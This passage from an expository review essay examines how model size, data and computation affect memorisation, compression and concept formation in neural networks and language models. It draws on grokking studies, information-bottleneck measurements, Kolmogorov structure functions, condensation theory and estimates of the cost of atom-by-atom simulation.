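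In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained small networks on half of all the division problems for a given prime number and tested them on the rest. For the prime 113, the training set has 6,328 problems, and memorising the answers takes about 43,000 bits. Song and Ye measured their networks' capacity at only 0.785 bits per parameter, so memorising this set should take about 55,000 parameters.

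You might expect networks to generalise at once when they are too small to memorise the answers, and to memorise first when they are large enough. Song and Ye found something different:

- The smallest networks learned neither the training problems nor the new ones.
- Medium-sized networks generalised without a delay, including some with estimated capacities well above what memorising required.
- Larger networks memorised the training problems first and generalised later.

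Song and Ye explain this as a race between memorising and generalising. They measured how long networks of each size took to generalise, and how long they took to memorise random answers containing the same amount of information. Larger networks did both faster, but memorising time fell more steeply. Memorising time depended mainly on how much of the network's capacity the data would fill. According to their fitted formula, memorising takes about 28 times as long when the data would fill 40% of capacity as when they would fill 10%. Delays began to occur consistently at about the size where memorising became faster than generalising. Across ten primes, the rank correlation between the predicted and observed sizes was 0.988, though the delays began in networks about a third smaller than predicted.

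More data can also favour generalising over memorising. Larger primes provide more problems, and Song and Ye's formulas imply that above a prime of about 168, no size of network will consistently memorise first. That threshold was too low, since they found consistent delays at 173, 181 and 191. But at 193, 197 and 199, every network size they tested generalised without delay in at least one of ten runs.

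These results show that networks can find a general method while they still have room to memorise. They are weaker evidence about everyday concepts, because no rule predicts everything about birds in the way that an exact rule accounts for every answer in modular division. Song and Ye also used a strong penalty on large weights, and their tests of deeper networks were inconclusive.

### Why would a network prefer the simpler answer?

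A common explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to reach simple solutions even when they could represent complicated ones. *Do Quantum Neural Networks have Simplicity Bias?* (2024) describes an experiment in which Valle-Pérez and colleagues gave untrained networks random parameters and looked at which yes-or-no functions they computed. Simple functions came up disproportionately often. If most real data have simple patterns, a network with this bias will tend to find them. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) raises the question of whether a bias that exists before training is still visible afterwards.

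Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that neither double descent nor the success of oversized networks requires a new theory. He recommends a very flexible model with a mild preference for simple solutions. His example is a polynomial with powers of x up to x¹⁵ and a penalty that is larger for higher powers. The fitted curve is nearly straight if the data lie on a straight line, and it uses the higher powers if the data need a more complicated curve. Across three problems and a range of sample sizes, this polynomial did at least as well as one limited to x² and a flexible one without the penalty.

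Wilson also uses a theorem that limits how much worse a model can do on new cases than on its training examples. For yes-or-no answers, with 95% confidence, the gap between the two error rates is at most

√[(b ln 2 + ln 20)/(2n)]

where b is the length in bits of a description of the trained model, in a code chosen beforehand, and n is the number of independent examples. A rule that takes 1,000 bits to describe, learned from 10,000 examples, has a gap of at most 19 percentage points. A rule of 100,000 bits needs about a million examples for the same guarantee. The complexity that a learner can justify therefore grows in proportion to its data. How much memory the learner has does not appear in the formula, because only the length of the rule it settles on matters.

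In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) object to explanations of this kind. Classical theorems show that a learner restricted to a small class of models will do about as well on new data as on its training data. A modern network can represent an enormous class of models, so defenders of these explanations appeal instead to the simplicity of the particular model that training finds. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that no theorem connects this kind of simplicity to success on new data, and that calling the model simple hides a substantial assumption.

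Wilson's theorem is a partial answer because it does apply to individual models with short descriptions. But it guarantees success only if a short description fits the training data well, and whether one does depends on the world and on the code used to write the descriptions. Simplicity bias can therefore explain why a learner with spare memory looks for general patterns, but not why those patterns should match human concepts.

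### What would more memory, data or computation change?

More memory on its own lets a learner store individual cases. The person with two apples of each variety could remember every bruise and still have no better idea which varieties keep longest. Extra memory makes categories more useful for prediction only if the learner had been discarding evidence it needed.

More data let a learner confirm finer distinctions, if the differences are real and its instruments can detect them. This fits the bird experts, who had at least ten years of experience and no extra brain capacity. A learner with little memory can also benefit from more data if it stores running averages instead of every case.

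Even with the same parameters and examples, more computation affects how well a learner uses them. Basareh and colleagues cite earlier research that found networks stored about one bit per parameter after seeing each fact 100 times, and two bits after 1,000 times. They also tested facts with regularities, such as relations that hold in both directions, as between siblings. Networks needed as much room for these as for random facts when training settings were tuned only a little, but less after a more thorough search for good settings.

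Computation can also find patterns that a single training run misses. Kim and colleagues combined eight separately trained models, then trained one model an eighth of their total size to imitate them. It kept 83% of the improvement gained by combining them. The original data contained the useful patterns, and a single model had enough room for most of them, but finding them took extra computation.

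These effects are hard to separate in ordinary language model development because developers usually increase all three resources together. Kim and colleagues describe a standard recipe that uses about 20 tokens of text per parameter. If each token carries roughly four bits of information, that is about 80 bits of text for each parameter, which can store about 3.6 bits. The text would then be about 20 times what the model can store, whatever the model's size, so making models larger in this way would never show what a learner does when memory is plentiful.

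## Do larger language models compress more or less than smaller ones?

Researchers can also look for compression inside a trained model by measuring how much information its internal activity carries about the text it is processing. In the most direct study so far, larger language models kept relatively less information about individual tokens and more about the surrounding context. Other tests give different results, partly because they measure the loss of different kinds of information.

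### Fitting first, then forgetting

In 2015, Tishby and Zaslavsky proposed that training a neural network amounts to solving an information bottleneck problem, in which a layer's internal activity Z is the summary of the input X, and Y is the correct answer. They expected Z to gain information about Y in a first phase, called fitting, and then to lose irrelevant information about X in a second phase, called compression. Compression was supposed to help the network handle new examples.

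Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, reported both phases in small networks. Compression began once the training error was small and took up most of the training. They attributed compression to randomness in the training method. In their account, the network's weights drift at random when few errors remain to correct, and the drift blurs details that don't affect the answer.

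Other researchers soon disputed this. Saxe and colleagues found that compression depended on the type of artificial neuron. *Information Theoretic Interpretation of Deep learning* (2018) reports no clear compression phase in networks of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones on unchanged. Both Saxe's group and Goldfeld's group found that networks could generalise without compressing. According to *Understanding and Leveraging the Learning Phases of Neural Networks* (2023), a 2021 review by Geiger concluded that compression is more likely to be absent than present.

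Much of the dispute is about how to measure compression. A unit's output is a continuous number, and two inputs that produce 0.7312 and 0.7313 are distinguishable in principle, so a network with perfectly precise arithmetic might lose no information. To get a useful measurement, researchers sort the outputs into bins. If a unit's output levels off at 1, many inputs end up in the top bin and information seems to disappear. The apparent compression may therefore be outputs bunching together. Bunching can still matter, because noise makes nearly identical values hard to tell apart, but the measured number of bits lost depends on the choice of bins.

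### Less about the token, more about the context

Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Is Forgetting*, looked for the two phases in large language models. They used a softer version of binning:

1. Run 10,000 samples of web text through the model. At each layer, record the vector (list of numbers) that represents each token.
2. Compare the direction of each vector with 100 randomly chosen directions, and convert the similarities into shares that add up to one.
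3. Average the shares over all tokens and calculate the entropy, which is high when the vectors point in many different directions.
4. Do the same for each token separately, such as every occurrence of "apple". The average drop in entropy is the mutual information between vectors and tokens.

This gives the amount of information the vectors contain about the input. A similar calculation gives the amount they contain about the text that follows. Conklin and colleagues divide the second number by the first and call the result optimality. When optimality is 1, the model keeps as many bits about the input as about the text that follows. They can calculate it for single tokens or for sequences of up to four tokens.

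The true bottleneck limit is too hard to compute for a whole language, so a ratio of 1 serves as the limit instead. The real limit may be lower, so a model with a ratio below 1 could still be compressing as well as possible. Rare sequences also push the ratio towards 1. If every four-token sequence occurred only once, the preceding and following sequences would each identify a single vector, and the ratio would be exactly 1 for any model. Comparing models on the same text is therefore more informative than measuring how close any of them gets to the limit.

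Conklin and colleagues followed three sizes of the OLMo2 model through training. The 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions first gained information about the following text, then lost information about the input and approached the limit. The 1-billion-parameter version completed the first phase, but then fluctuated and slowly moved away from the limit. SmolLM2, with 1.7 billion parameters, also did not approach it.

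The Pythia models showed the opposite pattern. The 1.4-billion-parameter model compressed better than the 6.9-billion-parameter model, which was still gaining information late in training. Both were trained on the same 300 billion tokens, or about 210 per parameter for the smaller model and 43 for the larger. The smallest OLMo2 model was trained on about 4,000 tokens per parameter. Conklin and colleagues suggest that the larger Pythia model needed more training, while the small OLMo2 model had too few parameters for such varied data. If so, the effect of size depends on how much text a model was trained on.

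The 1-billion-parameter OLMo2 model also used a larger share of its information to represent the token itself, and a smaller share to represent the context, than the larger versions did. For the word "bank", a larger model might keep less detail identifying the word and more about whether "river" came before it. So a larger model can compress information about the token more than a smaller model does, while compressing information about the context less.

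Across 47 models from six families, optimality for single tokens correlated moderately with average performance on six benchmarks (rank correlation 0.52). Information about the input had a correlation of −0.38, and information about the following text had almost none. Models in the same family often share data and design, so these models provide less evidence than 47 independent ones would. Optimality did not predict how well models follow precise instructions. The information that vectors contained about which of two answers people prefer predicted average performance better, with a correlation of 0.76.

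### Do models compress concepts more than people do?

Shani and colleagues compared more than 40 models with human categories from three psychology studies of the 1970s. The data cover 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as furniture and birds, with ratings of how typical each item is of its category. For each model, they sorted the items' vectors into as many clusters as there were human categories. They used k-means, an algorithm designed to keep the vectors in each cluster close to their average.

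They scored agreement with the human categories on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The models averaged about 0.55 at their best layers, and BERT-large, which has only 340 million parameters, scored 0.60. Agreement did not generally improve with size in English, but it did in Spanish, German, Italian and Russian, perhaps because the smaller models had seen too little text in those languages.

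The agreement figures should be read with some caution because the main text gives an average of about 0.45 for the models' input vectors, before the models process any context, but an appendix table lists scores below 0.3 for all the models it covers.

The models matched people's judgments of typicality less closely. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, so Shani and colleagues tested whether the vectors for typical items were more similar to the vector for the category name. For most models, the correlation with people's ratings was below 0.2. For Word2Vec, a much older and simpler method of representing words, it was between 0.35 and 0.44. A model with a weak correlation may still encode typicality in some other way.

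Shani and colleagues then scored the groupings by adding

bits needed to specify the group + average squared distance from the group's centre

with lower scores being better. The models' clusters beat the human categories at every number of clusters tested. Shani and colleagues conclude that language models compress aggressively, while people accept less efficient categories in return for richer meaning.

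But the test strongly favours the models' clusters, because the distances are computed from the model's own vectors and k-means is designed to minimise them. Human categories with the same number of groups can score better only if k-means misses the best grouping, or if the human categories differ enough in size to save bits.

Suppose a model represents four things only by colour, on a scale from yellow to green, with a lemon at 0, a canary at 1, a lime at 10 and a parrot at 11. A person groups them into fruit and birds. Each item is then 5 units from the centre of its group, so the average squared distance is 25. K-means, run on the model's colour values, groups the lemon with the canary and the lime with the parrot, for an average squared distance of 0.25. Both groupings use one bit, and adding that to the average squared distance gives a score of 26 for the person's grouping and 1.25 for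 the model's.

If the scale instead reflects what kind of thing each item is, with the lemon at 0, the lime at 1, the canary at 10 and the parrot at 11, the two groupings swap scores, although neither has changed. K-means should score better than human categories even in an untrained network with random weights, so its higher score is little evidence of what training does. A fairer test would be to make clusters from one model's vectors and compare them with human categories using another model's vectors or people's judgements of similarity.

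### Why the two compression scores disagree

Conklin and colleagues measure how much a model's activity reveals about the text it processes, whereas Shani and colleagues measure how neatly a set of words falls into groups an algorithm has drawn. The number of bits in Shani and colleagues' score depends only on the sizes of the groups, not on how much a model's vectors reveal about each item. When that number is the same for two models, the score compares how tightly their vectors bunch together.

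This second measure shows no consistent effect of size. Among the instruction-tuned models for which Shani and colleagues list scores, the larger model scores lower in one of these families and higher in the other two:

| Family | Smaller model | Score | Larger model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 1 billion parameters | 1.88 | 8 billion | 1.32 |
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 2.26 | 9 billion | 2.47 |
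| Qwen2 | 0.5 billion | 1.93 | 7 billion | 2.32 |

Their score also did not predict results on MMLU, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. The correlation across 13 models was −0.20 (p = 0.51). With so few models, a correlation would have to be about 0.55 to be statistically significant, so even one as strong as Conklin and colleagues' 0.52 would not have been significant. This result is therefore only weak evidence that compression is unrelated to ability.

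### Larger models and human readers

Another way to compare people with models is to test how well a word's surprisal predicts the time people take to read it. Surprisal is −log₂ of the probability that a model gives the word, so a word with a probability of one in eight has a surprisal of three bits. People tend to read words with higher surprisal more slowly. In early studies, models that predicted text better also predicted reading times better.

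Oh and Schuler (2022) found the reverse in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*. They tested 17 models from three families, with between 124 million and 66 billion parameters, against people's reading times for stories and newspaper editorials. In each family, the fit got worse with every increase in size. The larger models predicted names, nouns and adjectives too well to match human reading times. *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size* (2024) traces the effect mainly to the rarest words.

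Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, attribute the difference between models' predictions and people's to the models' memory. A model that has learned where Elvis Presley was born will predict "Tupelo" at the end of a sentence about his birthplace, while many readers never knew the name or have forgotten it. A model can also use a word that appeared thousands of words earlier in a text. Restricting models' access to earlier words often makes their predictions more like people's, which supports the idea that forgetting contributes to human expectations.

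Here, larger models seem to compress less than people and smaller models do, because the larger models retain rare facts. This is compatible with Conklin and colleagues' results, since a model's parameters can hold more knowledge from training while its activations keep less information about each token it reads.

Size is only part of the explanation. Oh (2023) found in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* that surprisal from most models fit reading times best after about two billion tokens of training, and attributed large models' poor fit mainly to the amount of training data. The effect also varies between texts. In *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models of five sizes on the same Chinese text and tested them on three sets of eye-tracking data. The table shows how much surprisal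 from models late in training improved predictions of total reading time. The numbers are comparable only within a row.

| What people read | 14 million parameters | 160 million | 1.4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detective novel | 1,216 | 2,506 | 2,642 |
| News reports | 365 | 508 | 396 |
| Encyclopaedia-style passages | 100 | 100 | 28 |

Zhu and colleagues can't say why the novel is different. It is the only story among the three datasets, but they differ in other ways too.

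Reading times may also be a poor guide to human concepts. Michaelov and Levy (2026) found in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* that language models predict reading times best when their predictions resemble simple counts of which words follow one another. Across three model families and two sets of English data, the correlation between this resemblance and the fit to reading times was at least 0.87 for sequences of two or three words. They point out that readers usually spend less than 250 milliseconds on a word, so their eyes may have to move on before the brain has fully combined the word with its context.

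Slower responses can give the opposite result. The N400 is an electrical brain response that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears and is sensitive to meaning. *Better Language Models Better Model the N400, but not Reading Time* (Michaelov and Bergen, 2026) used data from nine studies and found that, after the first two billion tokens of training, larger models predicted the N400 better and reading times worse. However, *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) reports that larger models are worse at predicting another brain measurement, fMRI.

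Large models may contain the simpler predictions as well. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (2025), Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues extracted word probabilities from models' intermediate layers. With the right layer, larger models fitted human data at least as well as smaller ones. When people read one set of stories at their own pace, the first fifth of the layers improved predictions by an average of 23.6 points, compared with 7.1 for the last fifth. When people had to choose between two possible next words in the same stories, the early layers improved predictions by only 1.6 points and the late ones by 31.8.

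*The Depth of a Prediction* (2026) notes that Kuribayashi and colleagues chose the best layer separately for each dataset and measured its fit on the same data. This favours larger models, which usually have more layers to choose from. But if the result holds up, a model can develop finer predictions in its later layers while keeping the coarser ones in its earlier layers.

### Splitting features

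Researchers can examine the distinctions inside a model more closely with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes the model's activity using a list of features, called a dictionary. Only a few features are active at a time. Many of the features correspond to recognisable topics or kinds of text.

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained dictionaries of different sizes on the same small language model and found that features split as the dictionary grew. The dictionary with 512 features had one that responded to base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits, while the dictionary with 4,096 had three, including one mainly for letters and one mainly for digits.

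This resembles the splitting of categories as β rises, but only the dictionary grew, while the language model stayed the same. The finer features show that the model's activity contained distinctions that the smaller dictionary had merged. They don't show whether a larger language model would make more distinctions.

The training method may also encourage splitting. It penalises active features, so a single feature for "green apple" can incur a smaller penalty than separate ones for "green" and "apple". But it does not penalise a longer list of available features, which makes each active feature take more bits to specify. If all features are equally likely, specifying one out of 512 takes 9 bits, and one out of 131,072 takes 17. A penalty on the total number of bits would show which splits save more bits than they add, and researchers could apply the same penalty to models of different sizes.

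## Is discarding detail the same as finding hidden structure?

Discarding detail is only one way to shorten a description. A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, and its temperature depends only on the average energy of their motion. A vast number of different arrangements have the same temperature, so nobody can calculate any one molecule's speed from the temperature. Replacing many detailed states with one summary state is called coarse-graining.

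A million digits of π look just as disorderly, but a program of a few hundred characters can print them all. This is structural compression, because a short rule replaces the list without losing anything. Arithmetic works the same way. Someone who knows that 2 + 3 = 5 doesn't need to remember separately that two apples and three apples make five, or that the same is true of coins. The rule also covers things nobody has counted yet.

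"Abstraction" can mean discarding detail or finding hidden structure, and more computing power should affect the two differently. A more powerful learner has less need to discard detail and is better at finding rules.

### The shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string, K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it and stops. Semenov, Shen and Vereshchagin (2023), in *Kolmogorov's Last Discovery?*, explain that Ray Solomonoff had the idea a few years before Andrei Kolmogorov published it in 1965, but attracted little notice. Kolmogorov complexity applies to a single object, whereas Shannon's entropy is an average over all the messages a source might send. Changing the programming language changes K(x) by at most a fixed number of bits, which hardly matters for long strings.

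Most strings have no short program, because there are far fewer short programs than strings. At most one string in 1,024 has a program more than ten bits shorter than the string itself.

No procedure can calculate K(x) for every string x. Hu (2025) explains in *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* that you can only approach it from above, by running more programs for longer and recording the length of the shortest one found so far that prints x. You can't in general be sure that no shorter program exists, so a learner that sees only noise may not have searched long enough.

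### A rule and what it leaves over

Most data are partly regular and partly random. Vereshchagin and Vitányi, in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*, give the example of astronomical observations, which you can describe by the laws of gravity plus the particular values that the laws don't supply. A two-part code makes this division exact. It first describes a model, which is a set S of strings that includes the data, and then gives the number of the data's place in a list of that set. The total length is

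K(S) + log₂(number of strings in S)

In the 24-bit string 001111001100000011001111, every bit comes twice, and the sequence of pairs looks like coin tosses. Stating the doubling rule in an ordinary programming language would take more than 24 bits, so this example assumes that the sender and receiver have agreed on a simple code. A 0 stands for the model "any 24-bit string". A 1 followed by four more bits picks one of 16 rules, including "every bit comes twice". Some of the other rules let the sender write out the first few pairs as part of the model, at one bit per pair.

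| Model | Bits for the model | Strings that fit | Bits to pick out this one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any 24-bit string | 1 | 16,777,216 | 24 | 25 |
| Every bit comes twice | 5 | 4,096 | 12 | 17 |
| Every bit comes twice, starting 00111100 | 9 | 256 | 8 | 17 |
| Exactly this string | 17 | 1 | 0 | 17 |

Noticing the pairs saves eight bits, but putting particular pairs into the model saves no more, because each bit added to the model removes only one bit from the remainder.

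Kolmogorov's structure function, which he presented in talks in the early 1970s, traces this pattern for any string. For each permitted model size α, it gives the smallest possible remainder:

h(α) = min log₂(number of strings in S), over all sets S that contain x and have K(S) ≤ α

In the example, h is 24 for models of one to four bits. It drops to 12 at five bits, then falls by one for every extra bit until it reaches zero at 17. Vereshchagin and Vitányi call the model at the end of the steep drop the minimal sufficient statistic. Smaller models miss some of the structure, and larger ones start to describe noise. For the digits of π, h falls to zero almost immediately, because a short rule accounts for every digit. A long run of fair coin tosses has almost no structure, and beyond the few bits needed to describe the run's length, each bit added to the model lowers h by only one.

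The structure function connects the two kinds of abstraction because a model is both a rule and a group. The rule "every bit comes twice" describes the data and also defines a group of 4,096 strings that fit it. The receiver can recover the exact string if the sender adds the 12 bits that identify it within the group. Without those bits, the description is a coarse-graining that has lost only noise, and the receiver can fill in the pairs at random. Vereshchagin and Vitányi suggest sending a picture of rain this way, by telling the receiver that it shows rain and letting them place the drops. A still shorter message would lose structure as well. If the receiver knew only that the string had 24 bits and filled them in at random, they would have one chance in 4,096 of producing a string made of pairs.

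### Patternless is not the same as unimportant

In *Approximating Rate-Distortion Graphs of Individual Data*, De Rooij and Vitányi extend this approach to other distortion measures. They argue that raising the rate beyond the minimal sufficient statistic isn't worthwhile, because the additional bits describe only noise.

But noise in this sense means detail without a pattern, and such detail can matter a great deal. The winning numbers in a fair lottery are pure noise, yet a ticket holder needs those exact numbers, because a typical set wouldn't show whether the ticket had won. The structure function can show which details are unpredictable, but a learner needs a purpose to decide which of them to keep.

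Whether a detail looks like noise also depends on what the learner already knows. De Rooij and Vitányi allow the sender and receiver to share background information, and use that information to remove spelling errors from text. A learner that doesn't know the language can't easily tell a misspelled word from any other unfamiliar word.

Epstein (2024) makes a more basic objection in *On Kolmogorov Structure Functions*. Vereshchagin and Vitányi proved that structure functions can have almost any shape, but Epstein argues that strings whose structure functions have interesting shapes are mathematical constructions that nobody will find in nature. For other strings, a very simple model already gives nearly the shortest total description. Roughly speaking, the model is a list of strings that programs of a certain length can print, and a string's position in the list replaces its program. This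 position is treated as noise, but it contains all the string's structure, including rules such as "every bit comes twice".

Epstein's argument relies on a postulate about which strings can exist in the physical world, so someone who doesn't accept the postulate could reject the argument. But his conclusion matches statistical practice. Statisticians separate structure from noise by allowing only certain models and certain ways of encoding them, and the code with 16 rules does the same. The regularities a learner treats as structure therefore depend partly on the models it can consider.

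### More time finds shorter rules

A limit on computing time restricts the available models too. Let Kᵗ(x) be the length of the shortest program that prints x in at most t steps. As t grows, this length can fall but never rise. Kolmogorov illustrated this with old books of mathematical tables, which often gave rules for interpolating between the printed values. The rules made the tables shorter but slower to use.

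Semenov and colleagues describe a 1979 example from Leonard Adleman. The largest prime factor of 2¹³⁶ + 1 has 21 digits, which look random to anyone who doesn't know where they came from. The phrase "largest prime factor of 2¹³⁶ + 1" identifies them completely, but is useful only to someone who can factorise the number. Doing so was hard in 1979, but a modern laptop can do it almost instantly.

The gap between the shortest descriptions available to a time-limited learner and an unlimited one can be arbitrarily large. For any time limit that a program can calculate, consider the first string of a million bits that no program shorter than a million bits can print within that limit. A learner bound by the limit has to store the whole string, but a learner with time to run all the shorter programs up to the limit can generate it from this short definition. This dependence on the observer is the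 idea behind epiplexity, the structural information that an observer with a fixed computing budget can extract from data.

More computing power therefore has opposite effects on the two kinds of abstraction. Suppose a learner has 20 bits of storage for the string of pairs. If it hasn't noticed the rule, it needs 25 bits to store the string exactly, so it must lose some detail. It could store the string exactly with five more bits of storage, or with enough computation to find the rule, which cuts the requirement to 17 bits. Either way, the learner no longer has to discard detail, but finding the rule also gives it a new abstraction.

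It may even end up with fewer concepts. Hu mentions that Greek astronomers once had separate names for the morning star and the evening star, and later realised they were the same object, now called Venus. Merging the two concepts didn't require discarding any observations.

Brute-force search is a poor way to find such rules. There are twice as many possible programs of 101 bits as of 100, so doubling the number of programs a learner can try extends its search to rules only one bit longer. A million times as much computation extends it by about 20 bits. Large improvements depend on better ways of searching, or on building new rules out of old ones.

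Some data also have little for a faster learner to find. Charles Bennett's logical depth measures the time needed to produce a string from its shortest program, or one nearly as short. A string of zeros is shallow because a short program prints it quickly. A random string is shallow too, because its shortest program just prints a stored copy. Bennett's examples of deep objects are the digits of π and the human body, whose simplest explanations involve a long calculation or a long history.

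Semenov and colleagues present a theorem that ties time even more closely to the structure function. A time limit can make the shortest program for x longer than K(x), and a limit on model size can do the same to the best two-part code. These two excess lengths give the same curve when plotted against their limits, apart from small errors. But the time limit that corresponds to a model of k bits is roughly the longest that any k-bit program can run before stopping. That time grows faster with k than any computable function, so the theorem doesn't show what a realistic increase in computing power would achieve.

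### Sorting information by the questions it answers

To learn one fact from a perfectly compressed file, you may have to unpack the whole file. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) is instead about how to organise information so that answering typical questions requires reading as little as possible. Its aims are similar to those of the theory in *Natural Latents* (2025).

*Condensation* (Demski, 2025) explains its theory by imagining an information desk. The clerks have a set of notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps answer. A visitor may ask several questions at once, and the clerk must then fetch every notebook tagged with any of them. The aim is to minimize the total amount of text fetched, without counting shelf space or the clerk's thinking.

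Notebooks on fluid mechanics and on population growth would both need to include an explanation of differential equations. In this theory, a concept corresponds to a shared notebook that holds this material. With the shared notebook, the clerk has no more material to fetch when a visitor asks about one of these subjects, and avoids fetching the same explanation twice when a visitor asks about both.

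*Elementary Condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) gives a small example. A fair coin flip sets the topic to animals or tools. Three words follow, each chosen independently and with equal probability from "cat" and "dog" if the topic is animals, or from "hammer" and "saw" if it is tools. The data contain four bits, one for the topic and one for each choice of word. The table compares several ways of storing them in files, including compressing everything into a single file.

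| How the information is filed | Bits stored | Bits read for one word | For two words | For all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in one file | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Each word separately | 6 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Topic shared by words 2 and 3 only | 5 | 2 | 3 or 4 | 5 |
| Topic shared by all three | 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Lowest possible | 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The single file and the arrangement with a shared topic take up the same space, so compression alone gives no reason to prefer one over the other. Only the arrangement with a shared topic takes as little work as possible to answer every question, and it is also the one that treats "animals or tools" as a separate concept.

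In general, the cost of a set of questions is

Σ H(notebook | notebooks with all of its tags and more), summed over the notebooks fetched

where H is entropy. Conditioning on the more widely tagged notebooks means that a notebook doesn't have to repeat what they contain. The total can't be less than the joint entropy of the answers, and Eisenstat calls an arrangement that reaches this minimum for every set of questions a perfect condensation.

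Condensation loses no information, because the notebooks must contain everything needed to reconstruct every answer. But the clerk leaves most of them on the shelf when answering any one question. So a learner can keep all its detail and still think in terms of summaries.

### Would two good librarians agree?

By Eisenstat's objectivity theorem, people who condense the same data well end up with corresponding concepts. In two perfect arrangements, each notebook can be grouped with every notebook that has all its tags plus others. The combined contents of that group determine the contents of the matching group in the other arrangement, and vice versa. If the arrangements are only nearly perfect, the match is approximate.

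This strong conclusion depends on demanding assumptions. Both people must be answering the same set of questions, so the theorem doesn't imply that a human and an alien with different interests would agree. A good arrangement must also exist. Perfect condensation is possible only if the answer to any one of a notebook's questions is enough to determine the notebook's contents. Kirchner's example meets this condition because a single word, such as "hammer", reveals the topic.

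A biased coin doesn't meet this condition. Suppose a coin is equally likely to land heads 90% of the time or tails 90% of the time, and the questions are about individual tosses. The natural concept to share is the direction of the bias, but one toss can't settle it. Someone who asks about one toss must read 0.47 bits more than the minimum. Someone who asks about ten reads only about 0.003 bits more, because ten tosses nearly always reveal the bias. Eisenstat is working on versions of the theory in which a concept only has to be recoverable from a large enough set of answers. These would suit concepts that help with many questions at once.

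Kirchner used the cost measure to score features extracted from small language models. On artificial data with seven concepts built in, features from a sparse autoencoder achieved 86% of the possible improvement over storing everything separately. They also did better than the other methods on the openings of children's stories. On random stretches of web text, no method gave a useful improvement.

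In one task, GPT-2 had to recognise a repeated word chosen from a pool of 50, and each method could use only four yes-or-no features. The sparse autoencoder's features each matched a single word, such as "gym" or "pen", and four of them provide about 0.56 bits about which word it is. Principal component analysis, an older method that finds the main directions of variation, produced features that were each on for about a fifth of the words. Four of these can provide up to 2.9 bits. Principal component analysis scored better, so coarse features were more useful when only a few were allowed.

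These tests show that the measure can rank methods sensibly. They don't test the objectivity theorem, because Kirchner didn't check whether two representations with good scores contain the same concepts.

### Does reading cost matter when storage is vast?

The theory assumes unlimited storage, so it best describes learners with huge memories. Concepts form because it takes resources to move information from where the learner stores it to where it uses it. That is unlikely to change soon, because Gholami and colleagues found that memory links have improved much more slowly than processors.

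However, a learner with enough storage could read little without using shared concepts, by preparing a separate notebook for every possible set of questions. Eisenstat's tag rule prevents this by requiring the learner to fetch every notebook that mentions any of the questions. Demski finds this rule artificial. Without it, the learner could compress each answer separately and fetch only the answers it needed, and concepts would have no role unless storage were also penalized.

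With Kirchner's three words, a file for every set of words would take 19 bits instead of four. With 20 words on the same topic, it would take 11.5 million bits instead of 21, which a computer can still store easily. With 100 words, it would take about 6 × 10³¹ bits instead of 101, far more than all the computers in the world can hold. So a learner with vast storage can store each answer separately when it expects only a few questions and knows them in advance. When questions can combine in many ways, shared concepts still save enormous space.

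Demski also points out that condensation doesn't account for how much computation is needed to work out an answer. A clerk who thinks quickly but walks slowly should fetch a short general rule and work out the answer from it, while one who thinks slowly but has every book within reach should look the answer up, as a machine might with a complete table of Rubik's cube solutions. More computing power therefore favours general rules over stored answers, as long as fetching information remains slow by comparison.

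## How much computation would it take to do without coarse summaries?

A learner with an extremely fast processor might not need general rules about apples, because it could calculate what each apple will do from the motion of its atoms. The amount of computation needed depends on the task. For ordinary (classical) systems, it grows roughly in proportion to the number of parts when following one sequence of events, but exponentially when checking every possible sequence.

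### Following every atom

Simulation programs calculate the forces on each atom, move all the atoms forward by a tiny step of time, and repeat. The steps typically last about a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds), as *Redesigning GROMACS Halo Exchange* (2025) explains. An apple has about 10²⁵ degrees of freedom, so if each took one operation per step, simulating a single second would take

10²⁵ × 10¹⁵ = 10⁴⁰ operations

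At 10¹⁸ operations a second, about the speed of the best current machines, this would take about 3 × 10¹⁴ years, or more than 20,000 times the age of the universe. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) gives the top-ranked machine's speed on a standard test as 2.198 × 10¹⁸ operations a second.

One operation per atom per step is very optimistic. Chen, Chen and colleagues used LineShine to simulate a block of magnetic material about 3 micrometres long, containing 1.34 trillion atoms (*Extreme-Scale Atomistic Simulation of Real-Temperature Magnetic Skyrmion Dynamics by Coupled Spin-Lattice Modeling*, 2026). Their figures imply that each step took about 24 seconds and required about 800,000 operations per atom. An apple wouldn't need the calculations for magnetism, but 10⁴⁰ operations is still clearly a minimum.

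The computation this simulation needs grows in proportion to the number of atoms because each atom interacts with only about 110 neighbours. Chen and colleagues achieved this scaling by leaving out the electrons. A full quantum calculation includes electrons, but the computation it needs grows with the cube of the system's size. Chen and colleagues instead trained a model on such calculations and used it to predict the forces between atoms, so even this atom-by-atom simulation relies on a coarse summary of what the electrons are doing.

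Extra processors can divide up the atoms but not the time steps, because each step starts from the result of the previous one. In tests reported in *LAMMPS-KOKKOS* (2025), a widely used simulation program reached about 1,000 steps a second for two kinds of model, regardless of problem size, given enough processors. At that rate, simulating one second would take more than 30,000 years, even with unlimited processors. This limit comes from current machines and software, not from the laws of physics.

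### Searching through possibilities

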